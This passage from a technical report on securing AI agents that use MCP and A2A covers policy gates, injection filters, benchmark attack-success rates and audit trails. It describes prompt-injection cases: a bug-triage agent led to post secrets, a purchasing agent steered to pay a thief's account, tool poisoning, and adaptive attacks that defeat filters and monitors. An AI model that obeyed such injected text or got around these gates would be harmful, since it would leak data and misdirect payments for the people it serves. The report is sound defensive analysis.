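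Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts public bug reports. An injected instruction leads it to read a file of secrets and post them as a comment. Reading the file marks the session as private, and the comment tool accepts only public content, so the code blocks the comment or asks a person. In the sample code, though, the comment tool restricts only confidentiality, so a stranger could still get the agent to post a comment containing only public text. The command that started Google's fixing agent was a comment of that kind. To prevent this, a developer would have to make the comment tool refuse untrusted sessions too, and the agent could then not reply to an outsider without approval.

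FIDES is experimental and off by default. It treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, which is the opposite of default-deny.

Google has put some of these ideas into consumer products. Chrome's agent has a User Alignment Critic, a separate model that Google describes as partly inspired by CaMeL. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only a summary of each proposed action and can veto it. This keeps most hostile text away from the critic, but a model still makes the decision. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes fixed rules outside the model that restrict which web addresses Gemini's agent may open or send data to. In that respect, Gemini's defence is closer to a policy engine. CaMeL's complete design is still a research system, as far as anyone has announced.

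### Where a gate can sit

An implementer who wants a policy engine today has to choose where to put it, and that choice determines which parts of the agent's activity it can monitor.

| Position | What the gate can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent code | The user's request, each tool call, and the origin of its arguments if the software keeps labels | Actions that bypass this code, such as those of a script the agent starts |
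| Network gateway | The login, the destination, and the tool name and arguments of an MCP call | The origin of the arguments, the purpose of an A2A message, and purely local actions |
| Operating system | Processes, files and connections, whichever program caused them | The meaning of a call that uses a permitted connection |

Only a gate in the agent's code can easily apply the rule about bank details, because it has access to both the account number and its origin. But that gate is also the easiest to bypass. Google's fixing agent could run other programs through `git`, and a check inside its tool-calling code would not have detected what those programs did.

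IronCurtain, an open-source project by the security engineer Niels Provos, puts its gate in a separate process between the agent and its MCP servers. That process allows each call, denies it or refers it to a person, according to Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026). The user writes the policy in plain English, and a model translates it into fixed rules. A poor translation could leave a gap in the rules, but they are then applied without consulting a model, so an injected instruction cannot sway a model into approving a call. The agent never holds the credentials for its tools, so it cannot use them to bypass the gate. Provos considers the project early research.

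At the operating-system level, *Tether* (2026) tries to recover some of the missing meaning by tracking which processes, files and network calls belong together.

The sensible design for the purchasing agent keeps the labels and detailed rules in the agent's code, holds the database login at a gateway, and uses a sandbox to block every other route to the database. The sandbox and gateway have less information about each call than the agent's code does, but they make it much harder for the agent to bypass the checks in that code.

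### Gates on an A2A exchange

In an A2A exchange, the purchasing company can place gates at three points on its own side. Before a message leaves, code can check that the recipient may read everything in it, which would keep the €40,000 ceiling from the supplier. When the quote arrives, code can label it as coming from the supplier and extract only the fields the plan needs. Before the agent calls one of its own tools, the policy can check the arguments and where they came from.

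None of these gates can check the calls that the supplier's opaque agent makes, so the company can protect a confidential design only by deciding whether to send it.

AGNTCY proposes task-based access control for the agents that receive such requests. So far, an administrator can list by name the tools an agent may call, allow or deny each one, and mark some as needing approval. The software checks these rules at each call, so a change takes effect on the next call rather than when a login token expires. But these permissions belong to the agent and stay the same whatever task it is working on.

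The proposed part would tie a permission to a single A2A task. For example, the purchasing agent could receive authority to place one order with supplier 112, and that authority would end when the task closed. The credential would name the agent, the task, the permitted action and the resource it affects. AGNTCY does not issue such credentials yet. Even when it does, no server will be able to check a call against the task's purpose, because A2A records the purpose only as prose.

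A gate at the receiving agent could check the operation declared through AGNTCY's suggested extension. Under A2A's guide to extensions, an extension "MUST NOT provide a way to bypass the agent's primary security controls". If the purchasing agent declares that it wants only a quote but its message asks the supplier to redirect an existing delivery, the supplier's agent should refuse or pause the task for authorisation, even if the login would normally permit the change. If the purchasing agent instead declares itself an administrator, the supplier's agent must give it no extra rights.

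Extensions can also restrict what messages contain. The A2A Project describes profile extensions, which require messages to follow a set structure. The purchasing company and its suppliers could agree on a profile for quotes that has fields for the part number, price and delivery date, but none for bank details.

### A policy for the purchasing agent

The following rules express the requirement in a form code can check. `origins` and `readers` are the labels the interpreter keeps for each value.

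```text
DEFAULT: refuse

place_order(supplier_id, items, total, bank_account):
    allow if origins(supplier_id) = {employee_request}
         and origins(items) = {employee_request}
         and origins(bank_account) = {supplier_record[supplier_id]}
         and total <= spending_limit(employee)

ask_agent(recipient, message):
    allow if recipient is an approved supplier
         and recipient is in readers(message)

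get_supplier(supplier_id):
    allow if origins(supplier_id) = {employee_request}

update_supplier(...):
    refuse
```

Suppose the employee may spend up to €50,000, and the supplier's quote gives a total of €36,000 along with an instruction to use a new bank account. Under the plan shown earlier, the proposed order has these arguments:

| Argument | Value | Origin | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `supplier_id` | 112 | The employee's request | Pass |
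| `items` | 40 pumps | The employee's request | Pass |
| `total` | €36,000 | The supplier's agent | Pass, because it is within the limit |
| `bank_account` | The account on file | The record for supplier 112 | Pass |

The code allows the order, and the money goes to the account on file. The quote has set the price and changed nothing else.

Now suppose the privileged model writes a careless plan that takes the account number from the quote. The quarantined model returns the thief's number, which the interpreter labels as coming from the supplier's agent. The other three arguments pass, but `bank_account` fails, and the code refuses the order. It would also refuse a genuine new account number, because it checks only the number's origin. The supplier would have to report the change to the finance department, whose staff update the record in a program the agent cannot use.

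The ban on `update_supplier` is essential to this. If the agent could write the thief's number into the supplier's record, it would read that number back with the right label on the next order and send the payment there.

Most agents have no CaMeL interpreter. Their model reads the request, the record and the quote together and then writes each argument, so the software cannot tell which text an account number came from. A company can still enforce the central rule by removing the `bank_account` argument from the order tool and having the tool's code look up the supplier's account. The model then cannot set the account, and the company needs neither labels nor a second model for this rule. McKerchar recommends a similar restriction for sensitive tools, in which a separate program holds the login and makes the call in a fixed form.

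Neither version would catch an inflated price. A quote of €39,900 for pumps worth €36,000 would pass every check, so the company would need a separate rule that compares the total with earlier orders or another supplier's quote.

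## Filters and stacked defences: what experiments measured

Policy engines are designed on the assumption that hostile text will sometimes mislead the model. Text marking, filters and training are meant to make that happen less often. This matters most where no rule applies, such as when the purchasing agent writes a free-text answer to a supplier's question. In published tests, the strongest new models resist nearly all individual attempts at prompt injection, but the results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker adapts to the defence.

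### Marking, filtering and training

With text marking, the purchasing agent's software puts markers around the supplier's quote and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. The best-known version is spotlighting. Microsoft combines it with a filter called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the quote so that the model does not lose track of the request. Both techniques take little effort to add, but they work only if the model follows these instructions.

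A filter, or classifier, is usually a separate model that reads text going into or out of the main model. If the filter flags text as unsafe, the software withholds it. Many filters are small language models trained on a mix of ordinary prompts and known attacks.

Other filters check how a text affects a model's behaviour instead of how it is worded. MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from an instruction in the results, since the second run did not include the user's request.

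Developers can also train the main model on examples of embedded instructions so that it learns to continue with the user's task. This training works less well against instructions in outside text (indirect injection), which is the kind agent protocols mostly carry, than against those typed into the chat (direct injection). Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection on OpenAI's tests, or one failure in 10,000 compared with about one in 35.

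### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one, whereas researchers usually test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences targeted jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves, and the rest targeted prompt injection.

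None of the 12 defences withstood adaptive attacks. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL, but they let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. They got past MELON 76% of the time, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

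These results are for a very determined attacker. The team did not tightly limit computing power, and the automated attacks on the filters used each filter's confidence score, which a supplier emailing a quote would never see. But the team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who had less information and still found successful attacks in every scenario tested.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop some careless attacks. SC Media cites a Google study from April 2026 that found such attacks on public web pages, with injections ranging from pranks and search manipulation to attempted data theft. The number of malicious injections had risen by 32% in about three months.

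### What developers have published since

Some developers now report injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of its system card. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July system card for Opus 5, which includes results for rival models. The last two rows are independent results from December, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

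| Model | Test | Success on one attempt | Success within several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% (10), 63% (100) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect injection | – | 20.0% (15) |
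| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | – | 2.3% (15) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's public tracker | – | 94.3% (15) |

Only rows with the same test are directly comparable. In those rows, Opus 5 let through less than half as many attacks as Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. In coding tests with adaptive attacks and 200 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). Training therefore seems to have improved a lot since the defences that Nasr's team broke.

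A model's resistance also depends on what it is doing. Opus 4.6, which often followed injected instructions when operating a screen, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Implementers should look for results from a setting like their own. A purchasing agent that reads long quotes does not closely resemble either of these two settings.

Developers do not all run the same tests. When VentureBeat compared four companies' disclosures in June, Anthropic had used outside benchmarks as well as its own, OpenAI had used an internal test of connected data sources, and Meta had no card for a closed model. These differences make independent results more useful. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now covers 78 models. The company funds these public tests itself, although it also does private evaluations for AI labs (Gray Swan, 2026).

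The tracker's results ranged from 2.3% to 94.3%. Open-weight models, which a company can download and run itself, generally did worse. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that chooses such a model for privacy or cost needs much stronger defences.

A model with a low attack success rate on the tracker may still be vulnerable to a new attack. Gray Swan takes its test attacks from public competitions, and somebody who studies one company's agent may find wording that no competitor tried. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor describes its benchmark as the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's tracker has since recorded a 2.5% success rate against the same model, so at least two sets of attacks can succeed against it.

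### Six agents, 14 attack routes and four defences

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested injections on a system of six agents that analyse company filings. An orchestrator divides up the work, and the other five retrieve documents, run code, analyse results, check compliance and write the output. The attacker can influence text that an agent reads but does not control any agent.

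The researchers defined 14 attack routes in four categories:

- **Direct** attacks (three routes) come through the user's input.
- **Indirect** attacks (four) come through documents, tool results or tool descriptions.
- **Inter-agent** attacks (four) travel in messages from one agent to another.
- **Cascading** attacks (three) mislead the orchestrator about where to send work, how to combine results or when to stop.

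They wrote 50 attack texts for each route and ran them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, reporting the highest success rate among the three. An attack succeeded if an agent did something outside its intended role. The agents' instructions already told them to reject unauthorised requests, and the researchers rewrote attacks that failed against those instructions. They then kept the attacks fixed while they added four defences:

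1. **Message signing with provenance.** Each message carries a signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it. Receiving agents quarantine unsigned messages.
2. **Sanitising at agent boundaries.** Software checks each message's structure and length, and a classifier looks for instructions in it.
3. **Tool access limited by role.** A gateway stops the retrieval agent from running code, for example, whatever its model requests.
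4. **Anomaly detection.** A separate monitor looks for unexpected recipients, volumes or sequences of messages.

The first four columns of the table are the paper's results. The last is their average, weighted by the number of routes in each category.

| Defence | Direct | Indirect | Inter-agent | Cascading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
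| Signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Role limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall fall from 31.2% to 4.2%, a reduction of about 87%. The starting figure matches the weighted average of their category results, but the final results average 3.2%, not 4.2%. The paper does not explain the difference. No single defence came close to either final figure, because each was effective mainly in one or two categories.

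The result for signing is hard to accept. If the retrieval agent copies a hostile sentence from a filing into its report, the signature stays valid, as it does with a poisoned Agent Card. The paper also lists only three of the four inter-agent routes as prevented by signing. The fourth, which floods an agent with text until its instructions no longer fit in its context, succeeded 28% of the time. If signing had no effect on that route, the average for the category would be at least 7%, even if signing stopped the other three completely, but the paper reports 2.8%.

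Role limits stopped every observed attempt to gain extra privileges, but indirect attacks still succeeded 34% of the time, probably because an agent can corrupt its own output without calling a forbidden tool. Role limits are still a useful defence, because the study counted a spoiled summary and a data leak equally, while a company would consider the leak worse.

The four defences added 225 milliseconds to a workflow with 15 messages between agents, an increase of 4.7%. False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. The sanitiser's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text. If that rate applies separately to each message, a workflow with 15 clean messages has about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm that someone has to deal with.

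All three models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the starting rates are probably too high for a system built today. But the tests used fixed attacks, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better. They cite a review of 78 studies in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

### Repeated tries

A success rate per attempt understates the risk when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

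```text
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With *p* at 4.2% and *n* at 50, this is 1 − 0.958^50, or about 88%. At the 3.2% that the category results imply, it is about 80%. The defences still help the company, because they raise the number of attempts an attacker needs for a better-than-even chance of success from two to 17. That gives the company more opportunities to notice the attack, provided somebody reviews the failed attempts.

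Real attempts are not independent, though, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. If they were, a 4.7% success rate on one attempt would rise to 38% over ten attempts and 99% over 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Later attempts add less than the formula predicts because attacks succeed early in the situations that are easy to exploit, and the remaining situations are harder. The formula is therefore useful as a warning that small success rates can grow with repeated attempts, but it does not reliably predict by how much.

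An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who works through a fixed list of attacks. The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the system. A stranger can send a purchasing agent 50 hostile quotes in an afternoon unless the company limits how many it accepts, but a supplier under contract who did the same would risk losing the contract.

### Layers with the same weakness

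Suppose a company checks quotes with two filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only 1% get past both. But the correct calculation is:

```text
P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)
```

If both filters were trained on similar examples, the second will probably miss many of the same attacks as the first. If the first misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 80% of those, 8% get past both, so the company is paying for a second filter that stops only another 2% of attacks.

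Nasr and colleagues found this kind of overlap when they combined several filters. Their attacks still worked, and they concluded that stacking more filters does not fix the underlying weakness. Models share weaknesses too. NIST, the US standards agency, analysed a red-teaming competition and found that attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on less robust ones. A small filter model in front of a strong agent may therefore add little protection against attacks that can fool the agent.

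In the six-agent study, the four defences used alone left 64%, 79%, 57% and 16% of the original success rate for cascading attacks. Multiplying the original rate by these four fractions predicts that 1.3% of such attacks would get past all four defences, but 3.4% did. In the other three categories, the combination did better than multiplication predicts. For indirect attacks, for example, the prediction was 6.6% and the result was 4.6%, perhaps because the defences caught different attacks. Multiplying can therefore overestimate or underestimate the success rate of fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker makes an underestimate more likely by searching for text that every layer misses.

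Layers help more when they fail for different reasons. Wording that fools a classifier does not affect a gateway that blocks the retrieval agent from running code, or an order tool that has no field for a bank account.

Published results for complete stacks need the same care. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, said the attack success rate was about zero when Opus 5 worked with injection detectors and a restricted mode in Claude Code. In the quoted statement, he did not say how many attempts the attacker had, which can greatly affect the rate. For Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the success rate in one browser test from 80.41% to 7.43%, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of a later system card. When the same model operated a screen and the attacker had 200 attempts, safeguards lowered the rate only from 78.6%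 to 57.1%.

### Benchmarks for MCP and A2A

General injection tests rarely cover attacks that depend on a protocol, such as a tool that changes after approval. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPSecBench*, built a benchmark for MCP with 17 types of attack, and ran each one 15 times on three platforms. Claude Desktop used Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform used GPT-4.1, and Cursor used its default settings. Four of the types bear directly on prompt injection:

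| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instruction in the prompt | 0% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Tool poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool switched after approval | 93.3% | 73.3% | 93.3% |

OpenAI's platform scored 0% for indirect injection, but it also refused none of the 15 attacks. The benchmark counts refusals separately, so by its definitions all 15 must have failed for technical reasons, which is weaker evidence of resistance than refusals would be. The tool-poisoning row also contrasts with the test of seven clients by Huang and colleagues, in which Claude Desktop blocked or limited every poisoned tool. Attacks with the same label can vary widely in difficulty, so an implementer should check what a benchmark's poisoned tool does.

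Yang and colleagues then tested two protections, MCIP and FAN, on 11 of the attack types. MCIP stopped 17.9% of attacks on average and FAN stopped 28.9%. FAN does not cover two of the types, which count as zero in its average. Without them, its average is about 35%. Both did best on indirect injection, where MCIP stopped 55.6% of attacks and FAN stopped 64.4%. MCIP stopped only 4.4% of tool poisoning attacks, one of the two types FAN does not cover.

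In some cases, attacks succeeded more often with a protection switched on. On OpenAI's platform, tool shadowing, in which one tool interferes with the use of another, succeeded in 8 of 15 runs without protection and 13 of 15 with MCIP. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. MCIP also roughly doubled the cost of a test round on two platforms and quadrupled it on Cursor.

A2ASecBench is a comparable benchmark for A2A. According to *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), it runs attacks through A2A's own objects and task events, records the protocol messages, and checks whether each attack changed the system's state or made it less useful. Such checks can catch a forged task update that a test of the model's answers would miss. *Agent-Canary-Mas* is also a benchmark. It compares pairs of tasks that use the same model, tools and connections, so that any difference in outcome comes from the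 protocol objects that a participant controls. In another benchmark, AIP-Bench, a multi-stage attack on commercial agent platforms ended in a hijacked payment.

Mahapatra points out that the dedicated safety benchmarks for MCP and A2A test each protocol in isolation, so they miss a hostile email that enters through an MCP tool and leaves as an A2A request. Researchers also test defences less often than attacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security research, found 44 works devoted mainly to evaluation. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, but only 16 also tested a defence.

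MCPSecBench uses scripted attacks, so its results are weak evidence of how well MCIP or FAN would stop an attacker who adapts to them. It also measures refusal rates only on attacks, so a protection that refused every tool call would get a perfect score. Implementers have to test for adaptive attacks and wrongly refused calls on their own systems. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defences. The purchasing company could let such testers attack a copy of its agent that holds invented supplier records, and count how many attempts each success takes. It could then run a month of genuine quotes through the same filters and count how many honest suppliers are blocked.

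## Audit trails across agents: recording who asked for what

Suppose an employee asks a purchasing agent to order 40 pumps, and the payment goes to a thief. The purchasing agent got its quote from the supplier's agent, which had asked a freight company's agent for a shipping price. Each agent kept its own log, and none of the logs looks wrong. The freight agent's log shows a price going out, the supplier's shows a quote, and the purchasing agent's shows a payment to the account in that quote. An investigator has to find out where the account number came from.

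*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives a similar example. A traveller asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The request passed through the traveller's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. Without linked records, the traveller can't tell which agent was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

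Kühlewind and Birkholz describe auditing as inherently after the fact. A record of the pump payment could help the company recall the money, find other orders that the same text affected, and fix the weakness that the attack exploited. It would not have stopped the payment, which is what a policy engine or an approval step is for.

### Six facts, and what the protocols keep

The investigator needs six kinds of fact, and neither protocol supplies all of them.

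| Fact | A2A 1.0 | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | No standard record | No standard record |
| Each message | Message, task and context identifiers, and a history that may be incomplete | An identifier for each request, but no shared history |
| The source of each text | Whether the client or the server sent it | Which server returned it |
| Each approval | A state that shows a task paused for authorisation, but not who approved | No standard record |
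| Each tool call | Nothing about the remote agent's calls | The tool's name and arguments, which clients SHOULD log |
| The rule that allowed it | Nothing | Nothing |

The A2A Protocol specification recommends audit trails for "sensitive operations" but doesn't define these operations or what a trail should contain. It provides no common log format and no way to verify that a log is unaltered. It also recommends monitoring for unusual patterns, such as a burst of new tasks or cancellations. These recommendations apply to the remote agent, so the supplier may keep a thorough log that the purchasing company can't access.

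The task history is a weak substitute for the purchasing company's own record because the remote agent decides which messages to keep. It may leave out brief status updates and anything sent before the task began. A client that loses its connection during a stream may also miss updates. The specification forbids clients to rely on a complete history unless the two sides have separately agreed on one. The company should therefore store its own copy of every message as it sends or receives it.

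Another problem is that the server creates each task's identifier. The supplier's agent issues one for the quote, the freight agent issues another for the shipping price, and only the supplier knows that the two belong together.

For MCP, the NSA found in May that many implementations log nothing or only minimal operational data. It recommends logging each call's parameters and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. According to Model Context Protocol, the July revision removed protocol sessions and their identifier, so investigators can no longer group calls by it. The revision also deprecated the feature that lets servers send log messages to clients. Model Context Protocol suggests replacing it with ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of tools for tracing software. Its Python software kit documentation confirms that nothing within the protocol replaces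 the feature. Losing these messages is a small loss for auditing, since a hostile server could write anything in them.

### One identifier for the whole chain

The simplest addition is a trace identifier that every agent passes on. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines a suitable format. Model Context Protocol gives this example in a tool call:

```text
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
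```

The first pair of digits is the format's version. The long string identifies the whole chain of work, and the shorter one identifies the step that made this call. The last pair holds flags, including one for whether the caller may have recorded the step.

1. The purchasing agent's software creates the long identifier when the employee makes the request, and logs both together.
2. It sends the identifier to the supplier's agent with the A2A request.
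3. The supplier's agent keeps the long identifier, replaces the short one with its own step, and passes both to the freight agent.
4. Each agent includes them in its log entries.

The investigator can then search three logs for one value and use the short identifiers to put the steps in order.

A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends carrying the value in standard HTTP headers, while MCP's convention, documented by Model Context Protocol, puts it in a metadata field called `_meta`. An agent that receives an A2A request and then calls an MCP tool therefore has to copy the value across. Ghumare says developers often complain about this kind of boundary because they instrument each layer separately. A2A's software kit offers OpenTelemetry as an optional extra, and Ghumare advises attaching task and context identifiers to traces from the start.

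A trace identifier is a label that an agent can drop or attach to unrelated work without breaking any signature. It also doesn't name the employee who made the request, and *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* notes that A2A payloads carry no user identity. A proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on Kubernetes, would send a user identifier alongside the trace. That would help an investigator find records, but the login tokens that name the requester are better evidence because a login server signs them.

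OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardises what each agent records. The conventions define names for spans, which are records of single operations, such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, along with fields for the agent, the model and the conversation. If all three companies used them, one program could read all three logs.

Recording the messages themselves is optional, however. A default trace could show that the purchasing agent called the supplier's agent and then placed an order, but omit the sentence containing the account number. Tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money, which is fine for finding slow software but could discard the trace of an important order. A company needs a separate store that records every consequential action.

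The conventions for AI and MCP may still change. Greptime (2026) reported in May that they were in "Development" status, with no public date for a stable version.

### What the supplier's agent can sign

If the supplier insists that its quote contained the right account, a signed receipt would settle the dispute, but a shared identifier would not. The supplier's agent could return the receipt with the quote and include the task identifier, the time, and hashes of the request it received and the artifact it sent. If the artifact's hash matches the quote in the purchasing company's files, the supplier cannot plausibly claim to have sent a different one.

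A2A 1.0 provides signatures for Agent Cards but has no signature field for messages or artifacts. An extension could add one. The supplier's card would list the extension, and each artifact would include the receipt in its metadata. The same extension could include a trace of the tools the supplier's agent used. An agent can mark an extension as required and reject clients that don't support it. A client can't require an agent to support an extension, so the purchasing company would have to require receipts in its contracts.

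The receipt doesn't show how the account number got into the quote. A signed trace of tool calls might, but the supplier's own software writes it and could leave out an embarrassing call. Receipts at every hop help more. If the supplier holds a receipt from the freight agent for a text that contained the false account number, the investigator can ask the freight company how the number got there.

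### A hash chain with three entries

The supplier could still rewrite its log after the theft, as could an intruder. A hash chain makes this detectable by including in each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft format for agent logs, gives the rule as:

```text
prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))
```

JCS is the canonical form of JSON that A2A uses to sign cards. SHA-256 turns the text into a 256-bit fingerprint, which "hex" writes as 64 characters. Record N−1 contains the fingerprint of the record before it, so each fingerprint depends on the whole log up to that point.

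A smaller calculation shows the effect. Suppose each entry in the supplier's log contains one number. To get an entry's fingerprint, add its number to the previous fingerprint, multiply by 7 and keep the last two digits.

| Entry | Event | Number | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request arrives for 40 pumps | 40 | None (0) | 40 × 7 = 280 | 80 |
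| 2 | The freight agent's text arrives, with an account ending in 71 | 71 | 80 | 151 × 7 = 1,057 | 57 |
| 3 | The quote goes out, with an account ending in 71 | 71 | 57 | 128 × 7 = 896 | 96 |

To hide that the false account came from the freight agent, an intruder changes the 71 in entry 2 to 25, the ending of the supplier's real account. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now 35, because 105 × 7 is 735. Entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, 57, so anyone who checks the chain sees that something before entry 3 has changed.

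A careful intruder would also replace the 57 in entry 3 with 35. The log is then consistent again, but its final fingerprint is 42 instead of 96, and only somebody who kept the 96 can detect the change. The supplier's agent should therefore include the latest fingerprint in the receipt it sends with the quote, so that the purchasing company has a copy the intruder cannot reach. Without an outside copy, a hash chain offers little protection against someone who controls the whole log, and anyone could delete the newest entries without leaving a mismatch.

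The chain preserves what the software wrote, even if it was false. Sharif therefore recommends that in higher-trust deployments a separate component, such as a gateway, write the entries and sign them with its own key. A log that records a refusal only after the event gives no evidence that a check took place first, so the draft requires an agent to record refused decisions in advance. For high-risk systems, it requires one entry before any payment and expects another afterwards. An optional field, `policy_ref`, identifies the rule behind a decision, the last of the investigator's six facts.

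### Competing drafts, no standard

Agents do not yet have an agreed common audit record. Several people have submitted Internet-Drafts to the IETF in 2026, but none is a standard. Sharif's draft appeared in March and reached its second version in August. It is partly a response to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically.

Kühlewind and Birkholz published the current version of their architecture in September. They work at Ericsson and the Fraunhofer SIT research institute. They propose four types of record:

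- **Interaction records** contain prompts, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents.
- **Action records** describe a tool call or service request at the point where it took effect.
- **Delegation records** show who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
- **Authorisation transition records** show each change in what an agent may do, such as a user's approval or an expired permission.

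All four share a trace identifier, and each points to the event that led to it. In the pump case, the investigator could follow the payment back to the quote and then to the freight agent's text. The records would show which message came first, but not necessarily that the account number in one was copied from the other. To show that, the software would also have to log origin labels like those CaMeL keeps for each value.

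The design is not yet a usable format. Its field names are placeholders, and it leaves the exact records, the headers that carry the trace and the rules for querying a log to future work. Its main candidate for recording conversations is the format that *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposed in February.

Other drafts focus on who holds the evidence. Emirdag (2026) argues that companies can alter the logs they control, and wants an independent party to keep the records. Hood (2026) describes an append-only log in which the audited party cannot forge its own trail. The log's receipts show that a record existed at a certain time, unlike the supplier's receipt, which shows what the supplier sent. Sato (2026), in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes another format, aimed at regulators. The April and May versions of these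 three drafts expire in October and November 2026.

An implementer who needs a log now should probably use W3C trace identifiers, which already work with both protocols, and keep the other fields simple enough to convert later.

### Privacy and opaque agents

The investigator wants the exact text and arguments, but A2A forbids sensitive information in logs unless it is required and properly protected. Employees' names, prices and bank details may all fall under that rule. Sharif would ban raw inputs and outputs from the audit record and store only their hashes. Companies can keep the content in a separate system with stricter access controls.

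That separation is sensible, but hashes alone are not enough for investigating prompt injection. If somebody still has the quote, a hash can confirm that it is the one the agent read, but investigators can't recover unknown text from its hash.

Hashes also protect privacy less than Sharif's draft suggests by calling them irreversible. A British bank account number has eight digits, so only 100 million are possible. Someone who knows the rest of a tool call can hash it with every possible account number within minutes and see which hash matches. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the company stores that value with the protected content.

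Deleting personal data is also difficult because removing an entry breaks the chain. Sharif replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that contains the original's hash, so the next entry still has a hash to match. But the tombstone keeps the old signature, which doesn't match the new content. Someone who can write to the log might use a tombstone to erase an inconvenient entry, so the company should require a new signature from whoever approves a deletion.

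Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the trace identifier can reveal the size and shape of a workflow to outside companies, and that the list of earlier participants can reveal who took part. A supplier might learn, for example, how many departments review its quotes. They suggest replacing the list with an opaque identifier at the company's boundary. The company keeps the key that links the two, so an investigator needs its cooperation to join the logs.

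The supplier wants secrecy for similar reasons, and opaque execution provides it. With a hash chain, the supplier can give the customer only the latest fingerprint and open the relevant entries to an agreed auditor if something goes wrong. This works only if the supplier recorded the events. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot help when a service refuses to record what happened, or when all the operators collude.

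### When an agent reads the log

A complete log of the theft contains the hostile text. If the company asks an agent to summarise the incident, that text enters the agent's context, and an instruction that misled the purchasing agent may mislead this one too. The danger is greater if the second agent can close alerts or release held payments. Signatures and hash chains don't prevent this, because the entry is genuine and the log should contain the hostile text.

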